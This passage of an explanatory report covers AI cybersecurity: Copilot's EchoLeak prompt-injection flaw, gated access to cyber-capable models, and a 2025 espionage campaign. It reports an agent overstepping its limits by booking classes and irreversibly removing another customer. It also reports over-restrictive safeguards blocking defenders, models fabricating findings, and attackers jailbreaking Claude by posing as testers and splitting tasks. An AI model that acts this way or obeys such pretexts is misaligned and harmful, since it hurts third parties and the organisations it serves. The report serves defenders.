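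Customers will probably still need these precautions after Microsoft fixes individual flaws. Aim's researchers told Fortune that EchoLeak came from a fundamental design flaw in agents based on language models, and compared it to the software weaknesses of the 1990s. Aim has a commercial interest in that view, but later flaws in Copilot give it some support. GCVE (2025) lists another information-disclosure flaw from October 2025, and Microsoft has published notices of more in 2026. They all have the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", but that doesn't prove they have the same cause.

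### What the supplier has to tell its customers

A customer can set sensible limits only if it knows what the product reads, where its model and data come from, and when it is likely to fail. It also needs to be told about flaws. Customers deciding in March 2025 whether to give Copilot to more employees didn't know about EchoLeak. Aim and Microsoft had a good reason for secrecy, since an early announcement would have helped attackers, but it meant customers couldn't take extra precautions while the flaw was open.

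Even a notice published after the repair may contain little that a customer can use. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, describes a later flaw in one sentence. Microsoft writes that it has fully mitigated the flaw, that users don't need to do anything, and that it published the notice for transparency. The notice doesn't include when customers were exposed, so a company searching its logs doesn't know how far back to look.

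The notice also labels the flaw "Critical" but scores it 6.5 out of 10, which is medium on the standard scale. A company that sorts notices by score could easily overlook it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to watch for unusual links and connections and to reassess who can access which data. "No action required" was true of the repair, but customers could still use this advice to reduce the damage from the next flaw.

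In *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, Stanley proposes a standard "buyer packet" that customers could request from any supplier. It would describe the system and its intended limits, list its components and summarise how the supplier tested it, including what counted as a pass. The supplier would also commit to logging, incident response and deadlines for disclosing flaws. For systems that take actions, the packet would state who can authorise what, and which updates invalidate earlier test results.

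Stanley wants the evidence to fit the type of system, because a statement that "testing occurred" reveals little. For an assistant that searches internal documents, he places the main risk at the boundary between data and instructions, which is where EchoLeak succeeded. A buyer could therefore ask whether the supplier tested Copilot with hostile emails in the mailbox or only with hostile questions to the model. Small companies probably can't insist on an answer unless suppliers start providing such evidence routinely.

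### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that a company can check whether a newly discovered flaw in one of them affects it. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the parts specific to AI, such as the model and its data. For its working session on 12 May 2026, NIST suggested 14 elements that a minimum version might include. By purpose, they fall into four groups:

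| Purpose | Elements |
|---|---|
| Where the model comes from | Version and provider; architecture, training-data sources, training settings and known limitations; fine-tuning data with its origin and licences |
| Whether anybody has altered it | Digital signatures; fingerprints or watermarks; integrity checks during operation; data that lets auditors confirm which model is running; a hash of the software package that runs it |
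| What it works with | Settings for the search database; system prompts (the supplier's standing instructions) and templates; the collections of documents it searches; outside AI services; the computing environment |
| How it performed | Evaluation datasets and benchmark results |

If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a public dataset, the employer that bought a CV model could check for it in a complete list of the model's data sources. The British code only recommends that developers pass such information on.

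The list would have been less useful against EchoLeak. Customers could have learned from it that Copilot searches emails as well as documents, and perhaps that prompt injection was a known limitation. But none of the 14 elements covers the filters on a system's answers, where the system can send data, or the reporting of new flaws. Some elements are also of little use to a customer that rents a model. Such a customer can't check a hash without the model file, so it would need the supplier or an auditor to confirm which model is running.

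Some people who commented to NIST thought an AIBOM was necessary for audits and for tracing where components came from. Others wanted NIST to remove the term from the Cyber AI Profile because the standards and tools were immature. NIST accepts that the standards and tools are less developed than those for ordinary software, and notes that AI systems contain huge model files, changing training data and complicated licences. Two suppliers could each provide an "AIBOM", and a customer's software could be unable to read or compare them.

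One option was to leave AIBOMs out of the profile and rely on software bills of materials, along with model cards and data cards, which briefly describe a model or dataset. NIST preferred to define the AIBOM as a supplement to those documents and put a minimum list of elements in an appendix, though it conceded that this might distract from the profile's purpose. NIST has not published a new draft, so the 14 elements are still a proposal.

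Immaturity is a good reason not to make the whole list compulsory, but customers have less reason to wait before asking which model a product uses, who made it and what its known limits are. A supplier can answer in a letter, without a new file format. Suppliers may be more reluctant to reveal training settings or system prompts, because these could help competitors and attackers.

### Official advice on adopting agents

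NIST has not yet published its overlays for agents, but adopters do have joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA released it on 1 May with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives, which could include dropping a low-value process instead of automating it.

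Each set of best practices names its main audience. The advice on design is mostly for developers, and the advice on development is for developers and vendors, though adopters can use both when choosing a product. The advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. An adopter can therefore skip the instructions on training a model without missing its own tasks, which for the invoice company would include:

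- Start with limited access and extend it gradually. The agent might only sort invoices for the first month, and lose permissions again if it makes serious mistakes.
- Check its authorisation at every request, not only when it starts.
- Require a person's approval before actions that would be costly or hard to reverse. The company or the designer decides which actions these are, not the agent.
- Keep logs where the agent can't change them, and hold any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.
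- Make the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain.

One of the agencies' examples shows why the permissions need repeated checks. An organisation gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, emails and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its normal work. Narrower access would have reduced the damage, which more logging alone would not have prevented.

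The guidance still doesn't divide the work clearly, because the agencies often address vendors and operators together. They recommend monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and asking it for fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action. A customer of a hosted product can do either of these only if the supplier has built it in. A small adopter would get more from the guidance by asking the supplier about such measures.

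An agent can also harm people who never chose to use it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Its user had not explicitly approved either action. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) cited the case in August as an example of an agent completing its task in an unintended way. No attacker had misled the assistant, so better protection against hostile emails would not have helped.

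Reports of how adopters have responded to these risks can be vague. After EchoLeak, TechSpot wrote that many of America's 500 largest companies were reportedly "super afraid" and were reconsidering their plans for agents. This is anecdotal, and a company can be afraid of agents without restricting them. The six agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities", so some adopters have evidently gone well beyond the low-risk tasks that the agencies recommend.

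## Organisations seeking offensive capability: restricted access to cyber-capable models

Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw by attacking Microsoft's Copilot, which made Copilot's customers safer. Security researchers increasingly want AI to help with this kind of work, but so do attackers who would exploit such a flaw instead of reporting it.

Authorised penetration testers and vulnerability researchers are the easiest offensive users to write guidance for. A tester works under a contract that lists the systems they may attack. A researcher may instead rely on a company's public invitation to report flaws, sometimes for a reward (a "bug bounty"). Both have a reputation to lose. A state cyber unit follows its own government's rules and usually has no permission from the owner of the network it enters. Criminals won't follow any guidance, so advice about them can only go to whoever controls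 access to the tools. For the most capable models of 2026, that mostly meant Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the British tests measured

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

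Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models sound formidable, so outside tests are useful. The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The hardest tests used "ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

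Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in May, finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. In April, Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office systems of that range.

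Ten attempts is a small sample, and chance could explain the rise from three to six. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it was unclear whether this marked a new trend.

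The ranges were easy targets, however, because they had no active defenders, they lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own after gaining access, but that it couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of danger to a large bank, but more of a concern for a county hospital with old software.

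The results may also understate what a determined attacker could do. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

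On 6 October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers that security teams can apply for, and moved existing members to the highest. The conditions below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | What they have to show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
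| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Identity, the nature of their security work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, stricter security, background checks | Two weeks, but currently longer |
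| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | None |

A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements are reasonable ways to check that a firm is real, but they favour firms that already have clients over talented newcomers, who may now need the model to compete.

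The first approval covers only independent research and work on the firm's own systems. To test clients' systems, a firm needs a second approval, usually as a "managed service", in which its staff use the model and the client sees only the finished work. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. A new applicant needs both approvals, so it should expect to wait at least three weeks before it can use the model on a client's network.

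State units fit the tiers less well. Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams, which test defences by imitating attackers, but someone with authority over the systems has to approve each test in advance. A ministry's testers can get that approval for the ministry's own network, but US Cyber Command can't get it from the owner of a foreign network. Anthropic also prohibits denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier, and a military unit might want those effects.

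The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page added that the company is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Governments may also be able to get access outside the published tiers. In April, Anthropic said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials.

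Anthropic has relaxed some conditions since October and tightened others. It originally aimed to answer every application within seven business days and didn't accept applications for products built on the models. By December it had set the two-day target for Defense Access and was accepting some defensive products, provided that customers couldn't direct the model themselves. From 15 December, Defense Access also requires a phishing-resistant login method and no longer allows long-lived API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model).

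### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI started with a broader programme. In April 2026, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after verifying their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It intended to rely more on these checks and less on restricting the models.

In August, OpenAI divided its programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with fewer safeguards, and Red gives researchers and testers models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on a set of advanced requests, such as developing exploits:

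| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes so little difference here because it removes OpenAI's separate filters for screening requests but not GPT-5.6 Sol's own training to refuse them. A hospital's security team could still benefit from Blue when analysing malicious software, but a penetration tester would hardly notice the change. The figures come from OpenAI's own test, which measures how often a model complied, not how good its answers were.

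On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra for authorised vulnerability research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety framework. At first, only selected Red customers could use it. At the end of November, an organisation still needed separate approval for it, in addition to Red.

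The gap between the tiers has also widened. In August, OpenAI said both were open to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November individuals could apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, Blue users get GPT-6 Astra with the same standard safeguards as people without approval, unless their organisation also has Red. Only Red reduces refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets fewer refusals from several older models but not from the newest ones.

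### What approved users accept

Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor approved users. Anthropic generally requires users to let it store their data, and people may review conversations that its automated systems flag. The standard storage period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI checks identities and account security and requires users to state that their work is authorised. For GPT-6 Cyber, it has added monitoring that compares the model's actions with what the user is permitted to do.

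Monitoring creates a problem for penetration testers, because their conversations with the model can list a client's unfixed vulnerabilities. If Anthropic stores these conversations, thieves have a second copy to target, and the client may not have agreed to the storage. Organisations that already have an exemption from data storage for certain Anthropic models can keep it. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control, but this wasn't yet generally available in early December.

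The requirements also give testers some of the security advice missing from the Cyber AI Profile, which doesn't list testers among its audiences. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires company accounts, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. These measures help a firm protect its clients' secrets. They also help protect the model, which matters after the reported breach of Mythos Preview in April.

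OpenAI recommends that customers specify which systems an agent may access, enforce those limits technically, review the agent's actions, and keep it away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. A researcher studying a copy of a program can follow all of this advice, but a penetration tester hired to test a client's live website can't keep the agent away from production systems and the internet, and will depend more on the other three precautions.

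### Official guidance and the law

NIST's closest guidance on restricted access is its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), whose second version appeared in January 2025. NIST recommends that developers anticipate how people could misuse a model, measure the risk and have suitable safeguards in place before release. Limiting who can use a dangerous capability is one such safeguard, so the access programmes apply the draft's approach.

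AI 800-1 is written for developers and treats penetration testers mostly as part of the risk that developers have to manage. It doesn't set out what an honest tester should have to prove, how quickly a developer should answer or where a rejected applicant could appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI have each set their own requirements for proof and their own response times, so a firm that uses both companies' models has to meet two sets of conditions. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but the new application goes to the same company.

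The laws on security testing predate cyber-capable models and apply whether or not a tester uses one. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. A penetration tester's main protection is therefore the client's written permission, which covers only the agreed systems. Independent researchers have less protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

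An agent that strays outside the agreed systems could therefore cause the testing firm to break the law. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to company figures reported by IBTimes Australia, when OpenAI left out its extra safety instructions, the model broke its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is a large improvement if it also holds on real networks, but a firm that ran 10,000 similar tests could still expect about seven violations.

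Few public rules specifically cover state units' use of AI. The AI Act excludes military uses, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, excludes cyber capabilities. In 2015, UN members endorsed voluntary norms against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure, but these predate cyber-capable models. A unit may have detailed secret rules on how much an AI agent can do without a person's approval, but outsiders can't judge their quality.

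### Who should have the tools?

The argument for restriction starts from the fact that finding a flaw and exploiting it take much the same reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that if anyone could use a cyber-capable model, misuse would come faster than software maintainers could review their code. Restricting access gives large suppliers time to repair widely used programs first. Anthropic makes a similar case, and adds in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knows, any other developer has safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

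The main complaint is also about imprecise safeguards. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in his own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line repair, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting days for an exemption, handing over a passport and giving up control of his data, when criminals can use models without safeguards and without anyone's approval.

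By Anthropic's account, he should not have needed an exemption, because its public models are meant to let anyone review code and fix known problems. He seems to have triggered a false alarm, which Anthropic acknowledges also happens to approved users.

False alarms do more harm during an attack. Bianco (2026) warns in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an incident. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, advanced closed models mistook its analysis for an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An organisation that expects to need Defense Access should apply before an incident, because even two days is a long time to wait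 with an intruder in the network.

O'Shei doubts that giving large companies a head start protects everyone. Those companies depend on open-source software, which is often maintained by people without a security budget. Independent maintainers may have to deal with many newly discovered flaws without access to the tools used to find them.

The developers have responded by offering money, free work and wider access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, and its Defense Access tier accepts individual maintainers. OpenAI announced a $1 billion programme for organisations that protect essential services, including subsidised access for those with limited resources. OpenAI also says it used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, and sent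 maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. Outsiders have verified little of this so far.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a cost of $1.2 million for the Linux work, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. Few volunteer projects could pay for a search on that scale, so free searches are valuable to them. But OpenAI decides which projects to search, and someone still has to check each proposed repair.

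Another objection to restricted access is that it makes defenders dependent on AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes these companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. Governments also influence who gets access. On 12 June, Anthropic suddenly suspended Mythos 5 for its partners, which according to Red Hot Cyber left defenders of critical infrastructure without it. Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. It also reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a British firm hired to test a British power grid may need American consent to use the model.

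Whether restricting access is justified despite these drawbacks depends largely on what criminals can get elsewhere. Some security researchers say the limits on Blue already put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers'.

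The supply of such models may shrink, however. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reduced the offensive abilities of recent models. The firms did so after China's government proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. If other developers do the same, restrictions on closed models will hold criminals back for longer. Nobody can recall the open models people have already downloaded, so the ban would mainly affect how quickly criminals get better ones.

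The case for restriction is strongest for tools that build working exploits, because a short delay gives suppliers time to fix their software. It is much weaker for incident response and for repairing one's own code, because the person blocked is usually a defender. OpenAI's August figures suggest that developers can treat the two kinds of work differently, since Blue lacks the filters that obstruct defenders but still completed only 2% of the advanced requests.

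## Defenders: the 2025 espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic and OpenAI now ask penetration testers to prove who they are. In 2025, attackers could make considerable progress just by claiming to be testers. In mid-September that year, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. It attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

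### What the model did

The group built a framework, a set of programs that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless on its own. The campaign had six phases:

1. People chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and the services running on them.
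3. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code. A person had to approve the break-in itself.
4. Once inside, it collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on further systems.
5. It searched databases and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service. A person approved what to take.
6. It documented everything, so that the group could resume an attack later or pass it on.

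Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In its shorter web summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic first wrote in the summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

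The 80 to 90% figure apparently excludes the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part of the whole system. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, and stressed that it still needed a human operator. Defenders should therefore expect skilled groups to attack more targets at once, but should not expect fully autonomous attacks yet.

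Claude also made mistakes. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The group had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These mistakes protect a target only slightly, because trying an invented password results in just one failed login for the attacker. But the target can check its records for an unusual number of failed logins.

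Anthropic stopped the campaign by cutting the group off from Claude. The sustained activity had triggered its detection systems, and over the next ten days it banned the group's Claude accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. The bans didn't remove anything from the victims' networks, so victims still had to find and close any user accounts created during the attacks. In one example, Claude had created an extra account through which the attackers could return. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had already handed its access to other teams.

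### Few clues for other defenders

Security companies that expose an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own networks. Anthropic's report contained none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no actionable intelligence and that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He said the likely effect on defenders' work was zero, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

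Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, was more sympathetic. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. A county hospital probably has no such agreement. It might benefit if its antivirus vendor received the indicators, but it would have no way to tell.

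Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar is partly good news for targets. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that penetration testers also use, so an organisation that could already detect those tools had less need for new indicators. Doubts about whether AI did 80 to 90% of the work are harder to resolve, because only Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do. Anthropic also sells the kind of product it advises defenders to try.

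Anthropic has since published more detail. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has sections of indicators, including internet addresses that attackers used. WDBO reports that it also includes pieces of malicious code and prompts.

### What a target could see

A chemical manufacturer could be on GTG-1002's target list without using AI itself. The company couldn't see Claude or the instructions the group gave Claude, and it couldn't have banned the group's accounts. In its own logs, it might have seen a program probing its servers, a login from an unfamiliar place and an unusually large database query, which are traces a human attacker could also leave.

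The manufacturer's defences were therefore mostly ordinary. It could repair a flaw before the attackers found it, limit what each account could open, and notice a strange login before the attackers queried the database. But Claude did in hours what might have taken a human team much longer, so the manufacturer had less time to respond between one trace of the intrusion and the next.

Few targets can count on the supplier of an attacker's AI model to end the attack. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model when the company behind it was likely to notice. An attacker that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no account for a supplier to close.

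### What the 2026 threat reports found

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the telecommunications company's annual study of data breaches. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches. For the first time in the study's 19 years, flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in. Verizon also claims that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

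Defenders have meanwhile become slower. SecurityWeek reports from the same study that the median time to fully repair a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations repaired 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. One reason may be that the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to repair.

Rapid7, which sells security products, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Neither set of numbers shows how much of the change is due to AI. Verizon's data also end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate the most capable models of 2026.

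More direct evidence of how attackers use AI comes from only one developer, Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 69% wanted help preparing attacks, mostly by writing malicious software. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one system to others inside a network (lateral movement). The share of users Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

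That increase is suggestive, but Anthropic designed the risk score and chose accounts whose activity it knew in enough detail. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. TechTarget reports that in Verizon's analysis, which also used Anthropic's data, fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Most of these attackers were therefore using AI for techniques that defenders already knew.

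The September report describes what the more ambitious ones did. Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Three cases are especially relevant to defenders:

- A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went unnoticed.
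- Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, which steals data and demands payment, got from one stolen developer token (a credential that programs use) to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- A lone French-speaking activist tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. They also cover only people Anthropic caught misusing Claude, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

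The evidence on impersonation by voice or video is weaker still. Verizon found that fake text messages and voice calls succeeded 40% more often than phishing by email, but that figure combines texts with calls and doesn't separate synthetic voices from human callers. The ShinyHunters affiliates also tricked employees by phone, but Anthropic doesn't say that they used cloned voices. Megas and colleagues warn in the Cyber AI Profile that fake audio and video take attackers little effort, but they don't estimate how often attackers use them.

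### Which defences change?

For many measures, AI makes the same work more urgent. For others, the hospital would have to do something different.

| Measure | Effect of AI | What the county hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | More urgent | Start with systems that attackers can reach from the internet, and allow days instead of weeks |
| Credentials and permissions | More urgent | Require a second proof of identity, remove unused accounts, limit administrators' rights |
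| Backups | More urgent | Keep older copies out of attackers' reach, and check a copy before restoring it |
| Recognising malware | Changed | Watch for unusual behaviour as well as known malicious files |
| Reacting to alarms | Changed | Authorise somebody in advance to block an account at once |
| Requests by telephone or video | Changed | Call back on a known number, however familiar the voice |
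| Estimating who might attack | Changed | Stop assuming that only large organisations face sophisticated attacks |

The Russian case explains the change in how defenders recognise malware. Security companies used to slow attackers down by publishing ways to detect their tools, which forced the attackers to build new ones. If agents can rebuild a tool automatically, a list of known files goes out of date much sooner. Defenders can still watch for what the tool does after it arrives, such as copying passwords or contacting an outside server, but this monitoring tends to cause more false alarms, which somebody has to investigate.

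Responding to alerts is harder for a small organisation than for a bank with a night shift. If the hospital's two computer staff read their alerts every morning, an attacker who starts at midnight and needs three hours would finish before they arrive. They could have software block any account that shows unusual activity, but this might lock out a doctor while treating a patient. The hospital would have to decide beforehand which accounts to exempt and how doctors could get back in.

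Calling back on a known number works against a cloned voice as well as a human impostor, however good the fake is, so the hospital can adopt it without waiting for better figures on deepfakes.

The last change follows from skill becoming easier to obtain. Anthropic writes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, including some in healthcare, were undergraduates. GTG-1002 wasn't interested in targets like the hospital, but criminals who copy its methods could well be.

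### When a defender adopts AI

After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic advised security teams to experiment with AI for detecting threats, assessing weaknesses and responding to incidents. It had used Claude to analyse large amounts of data in its own investigation, but it didn't publish how much time this saved or how often Claude was wrong.

The clearest measured results are for finding flaws. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 an AI tool from the start-up XBOW topped the leaderboards at bug-bounty companies such as HackerOne. These rankings are a real test because the flaws are in other companies' products rather than an exercise. But they don't measure whether a similar tool would notice an intruder in the hospital's network, or whether its repairs would work without breaking something else.

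Finding more flaws also creates work for organisations without AI. Each time a supplier repairs a flaw, its customers have another update to install, and Verizon advises organisations to prepare for an influx of updates. The hospital could fall further behind even though the software it buys is getting safer.

A hospital that buys an AI security tool becomes an adopter and has to protect the tool. It also takes on the weakness that hampered GTG-1002, since a model that fabricates credentials for attackers can also fabricate findings for defenders. These errors are worse for defenders because an attacker can discard a wrong result and move to the next target, while a hospital that believes a false all-clear may leave an intruder in its network for months.

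Attackers also study security products. The group with the undergraduates spent a long time researching a major intrusion-detection product and, according to Anthropic, found several previously unknown flaws in it. Others steal customers' API keys. In one case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key's owner pays for the computing, and the attack seems to come from their account. The hospital should therefore guard the key to its new tool as carefully as an administrator's password.

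NIST has proposed a less risky way for defenders to begin with AI. NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) is about paperwork, not about detecting or stopping attacks. MeriTalk reports that NIST released the draft on 19 August and took comments until 15 October. It has three sample uses, with prompts and the invented records of a fictional bank:

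- comparing an organisation's policies and strategy with the Govern function of the Cybersecurity Framework
- drafting a Current Profile, which records how far the organisation achieves each outcome today
- drafting a Target Profile, which records what it wants to achieve

The second could help the hospital most. Hospital staff would give a model their policies, audit findings and interview notes, and get back a table listing the current practice and any gaps for each outcome. NIST suggests that this could cut the time needed for a first draft from weeks to hours, but this is an example of what AI might do, not a test result. The sample prompt tells the model not to make anything up, but NIST concedes that it still might and wants qualified people to review everything.

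The prompt also instructs the model to list where its answers rest on documents instead of observed practice. This is a sensible safeguard because if a hospital's policy requires updates within 30 days, the model could record the outcome as achieved even though nobody has updated the scanners since spring.

The guide's suggested inputs include penetration test reports and vulnerability scan results, which would show an attacker where to start. NIST tells users to follow their organisation's policies and check how long a tool keeps data, whether its supplier trains on the data and who has access. It also suggests comparing answers from several tools, but each extra tool may give another company a copy of the hospital's weaknesses. The hospital could leave out the scan results, or compare tools using only the fictional bank's records.

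### What a small organisation could use from Thwart

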